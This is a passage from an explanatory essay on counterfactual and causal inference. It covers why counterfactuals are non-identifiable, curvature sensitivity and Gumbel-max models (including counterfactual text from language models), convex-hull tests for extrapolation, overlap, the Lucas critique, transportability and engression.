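| 140 + 5B | 140.0 |
| 140 − 5A | 135.8 |

All four equations give treated patients a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 5. On a chart of A against B, the population forms a round cloud of points. The equations differ only by a rotation of this cloud, which moves individual patients but leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use this idea to prove that the problem is general. Given any model with two or more background factors, they construct a second model by rotating the factors under only some treatments. The second model fits the data equally well, however much data there is, but gives different counterfactual answers. The only exception is a mechanism that rotation does not affect, which in effect depends on just one number.

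Most diseases probably have several background factors. Cancer, for example, depends on genes, nutrition, lifestyle and hazardous exposures. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) use this example in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* and consider it highly unrealistic to assume a single factor in such settings.

### A range instead of a single answer

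If no single answer is justified, we can ask how far apart the possible answers are. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that with two or more background factors, the average counterfactual outcome for a patient like ours could be anywhere in the range of treated outcomes, even if all the equations are perfectly smooth.

The reason is easiest to see on a map whose coordinates are the two background factors and whose height is the outcome. Untreated patients have one map and treated patients have another. Our patient's reading of 158.4 means she is somewhere on one contour line of the untreated map, and her possible treated readings are the heights along the same line on the treated map. The trial determines how much of the treated map lies at each height, but not where the high and low ground are. We can therefore redraw the treated contours so that almost all of her line runs over high ground,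 or over low ground, without contradicting the trial.

The *curvature sensitivity model* that Melnychuk and colleagues propose limits how sharply the contours may bend. The researcher sets the limit by choosing a number, κ (kappa). Any finite κ excludes the most extreme answers, and a smaller κ gives a narrower range. Even when κ = 0 and all contours are straight, a range remains because the contours on the two maps can run in different directions. For our patient, their formula for κ = 0 gives a range of about 135.2 to 144.8. This is slightly wider than the gap between the answers from keeping and reversing the ranks, but all of it is far below 158.4. One could therefore conclude that the drug would have lowered her reading, at least on average, without knowing by how much.

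Choosing κ requires some idea of how the treatment interacts with the background factors. A small value may be reasonable if the drug's effect changes gradually with age, weight and hormone levels, but not if a rare genetic condition could make the drug dangerous. Few doctors could turn such knowledge into a value of κ, so the model is more useful for finding out how much the contours can curve before a conclusion no longer holds.

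Melnychuk and colleagues report that calculating the exact range for a given κ is infeasible even for normal distributions. They approximate it by training a neural network with a penalty on curvature, but they do not know exactly which penalty corresponds to which κ, and some of the ranges the network produced were too narrow.

### Learning the equations with neural networks

In 2020, Pawlowski and colleagues proposed the *deep structural causal model*, which uses neural networks to learn the equations. The researcher supplies a causal diagram and trains one network for each variable to generate realistic values from the variable's causes and random noise. The trained networks replace the equations in abduction, action and prediction.

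Training fits the networks to the data, but all the rival equations in the blood pressure example fit the data equally well. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the counterfactual answers are right. Those answers can be trusted only if the design of the networks excludes the rival equations and those equations are in fact false.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, call two models exogenously isomorphic if the background factors of the first can be translated into those of the second, one variable at a time, so that the probabilities carry over and every equation still gives the same result. They prove that two such models agree on every counterfactual question. A learned model can therefore answer these questions correctly without recovering the true background factors, provided it is exogenously isomorphic to the true model. The translation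 must be the same under every treatment, and the rotated models violate this requirement.

Chen and Du also extend the guarantee to variables with several components, such as blood pressure, which has a systolic and a diastolic value. The first component must always rise, or always fall, with one background factor. The second may depend on that factor too, but must always rise, or always fall, with another factor of its own, and so on. The background factors of different variables must be independent, and the researcher must know the causal order of the variables. Several types of network satisfy these conditions by design. The conditions would be plausible if diastolic pressure depended on everything that affects systolic pressure plus one further influence. Without a reason to put one component first, the order is arbitrary, and it can change the answer.

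When no proof applies, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest training a second model to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactual answers as much as possible. In their test with one background factor, where theory guarantees a single answer, any disagreement worsened the fit. In their test with two factors, the models could disagree by about as much as a typical intervention changed the outcome before the fit got worse. Finding a model that fits equally well but gives different answers proves that the answer is uncertain. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that there is a single answer, because the training may have missed a model that exists.

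### When the causal diagram is unknown

All these guarantees assume that the researcher knows at least the causal order of the variables. *CAFE*, a method from Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), does not require this knowledge. Han and colleagues randomly generated many artificial causal models, used them to create datasets with known counterfactual outcomes, and trained a neural network to predict those outcomes. Given a new dataset, one complete case from the same population and a proposed intervention, the network returns a probability for each possible outcome.

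The theory behind CAFE assumes that every relevant variable is observed and that each variable equals some function of its causes plus an independent background factor. Subtracting the function's value from the observed value then gives the exact background factor. Han and colleagues prove that, under these and some technical conditions, each causal diagram that fits the data gives a single answer. With unlimited data, the only remaining uncertainty is about the diagram.

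They illustrate this with three variables, a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X, which all have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 1/2 with one another. Six diagrams fit such data perfectly, one for each order in which the variables could influence each other. Suppose we ask what Y would have been if T had been 2 units lower:

- Y comes before T in three of the diagrams, so it would not have changed.
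- T comes first in two diagrams, and Y would have been 1 unit lower.
- In the remaining diagram X comes first and T second, and Y would have been 2/3 of a unit lower.

If the six diagrams are equally likely beforehand, the answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With 1,000 observations, CAFE's predictions closely matched these probabilities, which come from treating all the orders alike because the data do not favour any of them. Researchers often know more. If the treatment took place before anyone measured the outcome, the first three diagrams are impossible, and the other two answers have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

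CAFE also performed well in a simulated factory with many unobserved variables, although no theorem covers such cases. It predicted whether a valve would have passed inspection if a machine had applied a different force. At one force it was right about 98% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% for assuming that nothing would change. At a higher force, where most results would change, it was always right. The assumption that background factors simply add to the outcome might suit a machine whose random errors are the same size at every setting, but not the blood pressure trial, where the drug halves the spread.

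### Outcomes in several categories

Ranks don't help when the outcome is one of several categories with no natural order. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the difficulty with an example of four possible states, here called A to D. Under the actual treatment, their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. Under an alternative treatment, they would be 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If a patient ended up in state B under the actual treatment, which state would she have ended up in under the alternative?

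One way to draw a state at random is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four segments whose lengths equal the states' probabilities, then pick a random point. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, D, every point that gives B under the actual treatment gives C under the alternative. In the order A, B, D, C, the same points all give D. Both orders produce the right probabilities, so no experiment could distinguish them. C is an odd answer, though, because the alternative treatment makes C less likely but not B.

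Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. The outcome may change from one category to another only if the new category's probability has risen relative to the old one's. With two categories, this condition implies monotonicity. In the example, the condition rules out C but allows both B and D, so calculating the probability of each requires a further assumption.

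Their solution is the *Gumbel-max model*. Each state receives a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. This procedure produces exactly the right probabilities. For the counterfactual, one keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. Here is one possible set of random numbers for the patient in state B:

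| State | Random number | Score, actual treatment | Score, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1.29 | cannot occur |
| B | 1.2 | **−0.19** | −0.19 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.61 | **0.31** |

With these numbers she would have ended up in D. If D's random number had been 0.2 instead of 1.0, she would have stayed in B. Nobody observes the random numbers, so we average over all the sets of numbers that would have put her in B. The model then gives a 77% chance that she would still have been in B and a 23% chance of D.

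Oberst and Sontag apply the model to a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compare an AI system's treatment choices with the simulated doctors' choices and pick out the patients whose outcomes would have differed most, so that experts can review them.

The model is reasonable if each category has its own separate influences and the treatment only makes some categories more likely. It can be implausible when the categories are stages of one process. Suppose a harmful exposure reduces the share of mild cases of a disease from 50% to 20% and raises the shares of moderate and severe cases from 25% to 40% each. Both become more likely by the same factor, so under counterfactual stability no moderate case would have become severe, and all the additional severe cases would have been mild without the exposure. A doctor would expect the exposure to make many moderate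 cases severe, so rank preservation would fit this disease better.

### What would a language model have written?

A language model is a useful test case because anyone with access to it can calculate its output probabilities for any prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler draws one at random. But these probabilities do not determine what the model would have written if the prompt had been different.

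Suppose the model chose "blue" when the probabilities were 60% for "blue" and 40% for "green", and a different prompt would have made them 70% and 30%. A new random draw would give "blue" 70% of the time. Under the Gumbel-max model, the answer is certainly "blue", because its probability rose. If the two draws were linked in the opposite way, so that random numbers favouring "blue" in one case favoured "green" in the other, the answer would be "blue" half the time.

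In a language model, the link between the actual output and the counterfactual one can be a matter of fact, because both can be generated with the same random numbers. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build a Gumbel-max sampler whose random numbers can be reproduced, so they can change a word and replay the rest with the same numbers. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. When they changed her name to Maeve, the replayed story began with the same search for the island but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of her ship, only the last few words changed.

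Across 4,000 altered texts, replaying the random numbers kept the continuation closer to the original than drawing new ones did. Chatzi and colleagues also tried a second sampler, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments. Its replayed texts differed more from the originals than the first sampler's did, although a token has the same probability under both samplers. Each result is correct for a machine that uses that sampler.

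If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate a text, researchers have to infer them. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work out which Gumbel numbers could have produced a given sentence and use them to ask what an altered model would have written. They defend the Gumbel assumption mainly by its long use in research on human choice, and acknowledge that other assumptions are possible.

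They used the method to examine an edit meant to make an older model, GPT2-XL, place the Louvre in Rome and change nothing else. The 75 original sentences placed the museum in Paris, but only 54.6% of their counterfactual versions mentioned Rome. Other details also changed. One sentence originally said that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while its counterfactual version said that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. With the inferred numbers, the unedited model would have reproduced each original sentence exactly, so the edit caused the changes. Their apparent size still depends on the Gumbel assumption.

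The assumption becomes harder to defend when a person wrote the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) infers random numbers that would have led a language model to produce a student's writing, then reuses them with a prompt that asks for a different score. The result resembles the original and may be a useful example for the student. But the random numbers belong to the model's sampler and do not represent the student's knowledge or effort. Treating the result as what this student would have written also assumes that the student's writing would have changed in the same way as the model's.

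## When does a question lie outside the data?

Researchers cannot use rank preservation to predict a person's outcome at a dose that nobody has taken, because there are no outcomes at that dose to rank. They must estimate even the average outcome from outcomes at other doses.

Suppose a trial tested doses from 0 to 10 and found an average improvement of about twice the dose. If x is the dose and y is the average improvement, the curves y = 2x and y = 2x + 0.01x(x − 5)(x − 10) both fit this result.

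| Dose | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 30 | 60 | 210 |

Between doses 0 and 10, the two curves differ by less than 0.5, which random variation between patients could easily hide. At dose 30 they differ by 150. A larger trial might tell these two curves apart, but no trial of doses up to 10 could exclude a third curve that equals 2x up to dose 10 and then falls because of side effects. Statisticians call it *model dependence* when the answer changes with the choice among models that fit the data about equally well.

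### Support, overlap and the convex hull

Overlap requires that each kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment, so that every combination of case and treatment is in the support of the data. Interpolation means estimating between observed points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them.

The meaning of "between" is less obvious with several variables. Usually, a point counts as between the data points if it lies in their *convex hull*, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. For one variable, the hull runs from the smallest value to the largest. For two, it is the polygon enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart.

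A combination of values can lie outside the hull even if each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose the highest dose doctors gave fell steadily with age, from 10 for 40-year-olds to zero for 80-year-olds. A 70-year-old on dose 8 is well outside the hull, because the highest dose given at that age was 2.5.

The convex hull can also contain situations outside the support. If patients could receive only dose 0 or dose 10, dose 5 is inside the hull but outside the support. The curves y = 2x and y = 2x + x(10 − x) agree at both tested doses, but at dose 5 they give 10 and 35.

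Some questions involve a variable that never varied in the data, so the data contain no trend in that variable to extend. One example is what would happen if patients also took a second drug that nobody in the trial took. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls answering such questions *hyperpolation*.

### Measuring the distance from the data

The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that models have more room to disagree the farther a question is from the data. Take two models that give nearly the same prediction at a central point x\*, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size. Between x\* and another point x, each prediction can change by at most its slope limit times the distance. The gap between the two predictions at x is therefore at most about

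(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x\* to x).

Both dose curves give 10 at dose 5. Their slopes reach 2 and 20.5 by dose 30, where the formula's upper limit on the gap between them is about 560 and the actual gap is 150. The proof gives only an upper limit on disagreement, so two models may still agree far from the data. A standard confidence interval does not reflect possible disagreement between models, because it is calculated on the assumption that the chosen model is correct.

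King and Zeng propose two checks that don't require fitting a model. The first is whether the situation lies inside the convex hull of the data. Mapping the whole hull is impractical with many variables, so they have a computer look for nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the data points equal the situation. If no such weights exist, the situation is outside the hull.

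The second check measures the distance from the situation in question to each data point. This distance is the difference on each variable divided by that variable's range in the data, averaged over all variables. A distance of 0.3 means that the two points differ by an average of 30% of a variable's range. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a data point as nearby if it is no farther away than the typical distance between two data points. This check helps detect situations that are inside the hull but in a large empty region.

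King and Zeng applied both checks to data used to predict state failure, in which each entry describes one country in one year. The variables included trade openness, infant mortality, population density and the degree of democracy. They changed only the form of government and asked whether the resulting combination was inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were inside. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside.

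| Imagined change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

Only 28.4% of the changes between full democracy and autocracy were inside the hull. Neither check uses the outcome, so the same figures apply whether a researcher wants to predict wars, economic growth or state failure from these variables.

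When a question lies far from the data, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of model. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found that one type of United Nations peacekeeping operation greatly improved the prospects of peace after civil wars. King and Zeng (2007), in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, report that reversing the UN's decision on whether to intervene in these wars produced hypothetical cases far from the data. When they let the effect of UN intervention vary with the length of the war, the new model fitted about as well as the original but made different predictions. Sambanis and Doyle replied that their original model fitted better.

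### Does a warning mean that the answer is biased?

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, argue that the checks are too severe for many datasets in political science. In their simulations, the checks often warned of extrapolation when it posed no risk of bias. Warnings became more common as the number of data points fell relative to the number of variables, which they call the "n/k problem".

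King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that the two sides define extrapolation differently. The simulations drew the treated and untreated groups from the same population, so in theory every kind of case could appear in both. But a normal distribution gives every number some chance of appearing, so by that standard no value would count as extrapolation, however far it was from the actual data. King and Zeng also reran the simulation and measured the distance from each case to the nearest one in the other group. This distance grew with fewer data points or more variables, so the warnings reflected a real lack of comparable cases. They accept that the checks may be too strict for a researcher who knows the population and the correct form of the model, but consider such knowledge very rare.

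In a randomised trial, the difference between the group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, even if no treated patient closely resembles an untreated one. A warning from the hull check does not change that. The warning is relevant when someone uses the same trial to predict the outcome for one unusual combination of characteristics, because that prediction has to rely on a model.

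### Why many variables make it harder

Outside randomised trials, researchers usually adjust for characteristics that might have influenced both treatment and outcome. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more of them makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes the treatment easier to predict, which makes overlap less likely.

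Suppose that half of all patients receive a treatment and that their records list 100 unrelated yes-or-no characteristics, each present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Any single characteristic is a poor guide to who received the treatment, but counting how many each patient has would let us guess correctly for about 98% of patients. Only about 6% of patients would have a treatment probability between 10% and 90%.

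*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is a general problem. Many modern methods need *strict overlap*, meaning that every patient's probability of treatment stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. If the probabilities must stay between 10% and 90% and half the patients receive treatment, the paper's formula implies that the treated and untreated groups can differ by at most about 13 percentage points, on average, across 100 unrelated characteristics. For 1,000 characteristics, the limit is about 4 points. Strongly correlated characteristics allow larger differences because they largely repeat the same information.

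A common remedy is to drop the patients whose treatment was too predictable. In the example, this would remove about 94% of them, and the result would describe only the remaining 6% unless the treatment had the same effect on everyone. D'Amour and colleagues point out that overlap is easier to achieve if treatment depends on only a few characteristics. Overlap in a summary score is also enough if the score contains all the information the characteristics provide about the outcome. Both conditions are further assumptions about how the data arose.

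The convex hull has a similar problem. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 variables, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point is very likely to fall inside the hull only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

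Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a neural network to describe each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of 100,000 test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Whether a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on how many underlying ways the data vary. Points on a circle vary only in their position along it, but the smallest flat space that contains them has two dimensions, and a new point on the circle always falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones.

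### What could replace the hull?

Image classifiers often do well on test photographs that lie outside the convex hull of their training data. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a case lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform on it, and they call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. When the data have many variables, the hull excludes nearly all new cases, even those from the training distribution. It can also include situations that could never have appeared in the data, if there are few variables.

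Despite their result, distance from the training data can still cause errors. The test photographs came from the same kind of source as the training photographs, whereas nothing in the data resembles a dose of 30 or an autocratic Canada. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all test images fall outside the training hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Measured accuracy often falls as cases become less like the training data, so how far a case lies outside the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside.

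Several alternatives therefore use degrees of extrapolation:

- **Share of the change.** *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of exposure to mixtures of pesticides, discusses a measure of how much of an imagined change lies outside the hull. For a change from dose 5 to dose 30 with data up to 10, the share is 20/25, or 80%.
- **A margin.** *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) considers the ordinary hull possibly too conservative and describes an enlarged version.
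- **Learned features.** *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) measures distance between the features that a network computes from its inputs, because a point that lies between the training inputs can still lie outside the training data in those features.

The last option depends on the network having learned the right features. If a variable hardly changed during training, the network may ignore it, and a case with an extreme value of that variable could then seem close to the data.

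No measure of distance from the data is enough to show how wrong a prediction could be, because that also depends on how fast the outcome changes. Going 20 units beyond the observed doses of a drug matters little if the outcome barely changes with the dose.

### What a limit on slope buys

If we assume a limit on how fast the outcome can change with dose, we can calculate a range of possible answers, which widens with distance from the data. Suppose the curve passes through 20 at dose 10 and its slope is always between −3 and 3. At dose 12, the curve must lie between 14 and 26. By dose 30, it could have risen or fallen by as much as 60, so the range is −40 to 80. If we also assume that a higher dose never reduces the improvement, the range at dose 30 narrows to between 20 and 80.

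The data cannot confirm such a limit. A limit of 3 holds for the second curve between doses 0 and 10, where the slope never exceeds 2.5, but it fails at about dose 11.5, where the slope passes 3. At dose 30 the curve's value is 210, far above the maximum of 80 that the limit implies.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same idea to evaluate policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each case. The aim is to estimate how well a new policy would work from data collected under an old one. Where the old policy sometimes took the action that the new one would take, standard methods can estimate the result. Where it never did, Khan and colleagues calculate bounds from the most similar cases that did receive the action. If μ(xⱼ) is the average outcome of the action for cases like xⱼ, and L is the slope limit, then the average outcome for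 cases like x is

- at least the largest value of μ(xⱼ) − L × (distance from x to xⱼ);
- at most the smallest value of μ(xⱼ) + L × (distance from x to xⱼ).

Averaging these limits over the cases without overlap and adding the estimate for the rest gives a range for the whole policy. Khan and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible under the slope assumption alone, even with unlimited data.

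Khan and colleagues tested the method on records of which news articles Yahoo showed visitors in 2009 and whether they clicked. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could estimate any policy's true click rate directly for comparison. They kept only the records that fitted a policy of never showing certain articles to certain visitors, then used them to evaluate four policies that sometimes showed those visitors those articles. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases lacked overlap. A model that simply extrapolated overestimated the click rates. With a slope limit of 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those based only on the fact that a visitor either clicks or does not. With larger limits, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

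The steepest slope in the data gives only a minimum for the limit, so Khan and colleagues advise against settling on one value in advance. For example, someone might adopt one of the policies only if its click rate were at least 4.5%. They could rely on the bounds if the limit were 0.5 or less, so they would have to judge whether a limit that low is plausible.

Slope limits are much less useful with many variables, because most cases are far apart. Two patients who differ by 0.5 on each of 100 characteristics, all scaled from 0 to 1, are 5 units apart in straight-line distance. Even a slope limit of 0.2 would allow the probability of recovery to be 0 for one patient and 1 for the other.

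Stronger assumptions about smoothness can allow accurate answers much farther from the data. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies *holomorphic* functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. This excludes the third dose curve, which equals 2x up to dose 10 and then bends, but not the second, so the theorems also require limits on how the function behaves near the region of interest. Under those limits, the error outside the training region shrinks towards zero as accurate data accumulate, and the smoother the function, the farther out this holds. Having many variables can even help if the function depends more and more smoothly on the later ones.

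Adcock and colleagues tested neural networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on equations for fluid flow. As the training data increased, the networks kept improving outside the training region, though more slowly than inside it. The functions they learned were smooth, as are the solutions to many equations in physics. The effects of a drug that becomes toxic above some dose may not vary so smoothly. A trial that stops below that dose cannot reveal the change, so the case for smoothness has to come from knowledge of how the drug works.

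## What can justify an answer where there are no data?

A prediction outside the data depends on the assumption that some mechanism works the same way in the new situation. Doctors who know how the liver breaks down a drug can predict its level in the blood at an untested higher dose, provided the liver still breaks it down the same way as at lower doses. Sometimes the new situation changes the mechanism itself, a problem economists have debated since the 1970s.

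### The Lucas critique

Economists in the 1960s knew that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Many of their statistical models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models could not support this conclusion. People's decisions depend on their expectations, which a new policy changes, so a relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

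In one of Lucas's examples, sellers see the price of their own goods rise but can't immediately tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising. If inflation is higher than they expected, they mistake part of it for extra demand and produce more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that k is 0.5, output is in percent, and sellers expect inflation of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with many years of such data would find that each extra point of inflation comes with 0.5% more output, and could use this relation to make good forecasts. If inflation were then held at 6%, sellers would come to expect 6% and output would return to normal, whereas the relation implies that output would stay 2% above normal. More data from the old policy would make the estimate more precise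 without revealing this error.

Lucas also calculated how large such errors could be for a tax credit on business investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had forecast the effects of US tax policy by assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a stronger reason to invest at once than a permanent one does. If the credit is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one, introducing it raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as their method predicts. In the most extreme case, the ratio is about 7. Both figures come from a simplified model in which firms adjust within a year, and a more realistic delay would probably reduce them.

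The usual reply to the critique is to build models from things that policy does not change. In the inflation example, sellers' willingness to produce more for a better relative price depends on technology and preferences, which Lucas expected to be fairly stable. The economist estimates this willingness from past data and works out sellers' expectations from the policy under consideration. Such a model correctly predicts that steady inflation of 6% brings no lasting gain in output. But the model works only if people understand the new policy, and Lucas saw no prospect of predicting how they would respond to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

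Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the remedy is open to the same critique, even when the policy is announced. People who know that governments sometimes change their policies will allow for another change, so they may not behave as they would if they believed the policy was permanent.

### Applying a trial to another population

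Moving from one population to another also requires a judgement about which mechanisms stay the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this the problem of *transportability*. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.10 in young people and 0.30 in old people. Half the participants are young, so the average effect is 0.20. In a second city, 80% of people are old. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the average effect in the second city is

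0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26.

The general formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where the sum runs over all values of a characteristic z, such as age. The first factor is the probability of outcome y in the trial among people with that characteristic who receive treatment x. The second is the share of such people in the new population.

To justify the formula, researchers need a reason to believe that the effect at each age is the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim record such beliefs in a *selection diagram*, which is a causal diagram with an extra arrow pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Here an arrow would point to age but not to recovery. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations, and that assumption may be false.

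Their example of language skill shows that researchers may be unable to tell from the data which formula is correct. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and that all the old participants had high skill and all the young ones had low skill. The effect then appears to be 0.10 for low skill and 0.30 for high skill, although skill itself makes no difference to the treatment's effect. In the second city, 80% of people have high skill. If that is because 80% are old, the average effect there is 0.26. But if half the city's people are young, as in the trial, and many young people there learn the language earlier, the average effect is 0.20 and reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer. Without data on age, researchers cannot tell which explanation is true.

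The formula gives no answer for an age group the trial never included. Suppose a third city's population is 20% children, 40% young adults and 40% old adults. The adults contribute 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 to the average effect. The effect on children could be anything from −1 to 1, so the city's average effect could be anything from −0.04 to 0.36. According to *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019), researchers can in principle test whether every kind of person in the new population had a chance of joining the trial, but they cannot use the same data to test whether the effects carry over.

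Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, examined attempts to work around such a gap. They used a real trial of two text messages, one offering a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other offering a test at a walk-in clinic. They removed all the women from the data and tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic population that was 57% women. Among the men, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered the clinic test. Depending on how the women responded, offering the kit could have done anything from lowering the testing rate in the simulated population by about 44 percentage points to raising it by about 71.

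Two common workarounds are to estimate the effect for men only and to leave gender out of the analysis. Both overestimated the effect on the whole clinic population because the kit worked better for men. Zivich and colleagues then added outside information about how women's responses differ from men's. The estimate nearly matched the one from the full trial when this information was accurate, but was again too high when they reversed the difference. The accurate information came from the women they had removed, so the test shows that the calculation works with the right information, but not how often anyone would have it.

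### Applying a counterfactual to another population

Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2022), in *Counterfactual Transportability*, work out when data from other populations can answer counterfactual questions. In one of their examples, researchers want to know what people who chose a computer science degree would have earned with a different degree. They have no data from the region in question, but they have two other sources:

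- In a second region, a scholarship programme let students take any degree regardless of their social and economic background. Its results show how much people from each background earn with each degree.
- In a third region, records show the backgrounds of people who choose computer science.

The researchers can take the earnings for each background from the second region and average them using the mix of backgrounds from the third. This gives the right answer even if the second region has a different mix of backgrounds and graduates in the third enter different occupations. It requires that earnings in the second region depend on degree, occupation and background in the same way as in the region of interest, and that people with each background in the third region choose degrees in the same way as those in the region of interest.

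Correa and colleagues' algorithm takes causal diagrams and data from any number of populations and returns a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, no formula can give the answer without further assumptions. It always fails for the share of patients whom a treatment helps, even if the populations are identical, because that share depends on both potential outcomes of each patient. If the treatment harms nobody in either city, the share is 20% in the first city's trial and 26% in the second city.

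### Restricting the form of the mechanism

Reweighting cannot help with a dose that nobody in any population has taken, and neither can more data of the same kind. *Position* (2026) proves that when two mechanisms fit the data but imply different answers, any estimation method will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Researchers therefore often rule out rival mechanisms by restricting the mathematical form a mechanism can take.

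The simplest restriction is that the effects of separate interventions add up, an assumption biologists use as a baseline in gene experiments. If it holds, tests of each intervention alone determine the result of every combination. Suppose that 10% of patients recover without treatment, 20% with drug A and 30% with drug B. Drug A adds 10 percentage points and drug B adds 20, so if the effects add, 40% will recover with both drugs. But drug A also doubles the recovery rate and drug B triples it, so if the effects multiply, 60% will recover. Both rules fit the single-drug data exactly. Choosing between them requires knowing how the drugs work together or testing the combination.

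A less obvious restriction concerns the random variation between patients. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two equations:

- outcome = g(dose) + noise
- outcome = g(dose + noise)

The first equation would suit noise from errors in measuring the outcome. The second would suit noise from differences in how much of the drug patients absorbed, so that one patient on dose 10 responded like a typical patient on dose 12. Under the second equation, outcomes within the tested range contain information about doses beyond it.

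Suppose that doses in a trial went up to 10 and that the outcome always rises with the dose. If the patient at the 84th percentile at dose 8 has the same outcome as the median patient at dose 10, she responds as if her dose were 2 units higher. The noise has the same distribution at every dose, so the patient at the 84th percentile at dose 10 responds as if she had taken 12. Her outcome is therefore the median outcome to expect at dose 12, although no patient took that dose.

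Shen and Meinshausen prove that this reasoning works in general if g is smooth and either always rises or always falls, and if the noise has some chance of taking any value, however large. Then all models of the second form that match the whole distribution of outcomes at every tested dose also agree at every other dose. Models of the first form that meet the same conditions can disagree there without limit. The average outcome at each dose does not show how the noise enters, so engression trains a neural network to generate outcomes with the same whole distribution as the real ones.

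Real trials have a limited number of patients, and real noise may have a maximum size. If no patient responds as if her dose were more than 4 units higher, a trial of doses up to 10 contains no information about doses above 14. Shen and Meinshausen observed a similar limit when they used the level of one air pollutant to predict another. They trained networks on the quarter of the measurements with the lowest levels of the first pollutant. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond that range and then began to drift, while the predictions of ordinary regression with the same networks scattered widely just outside the range.

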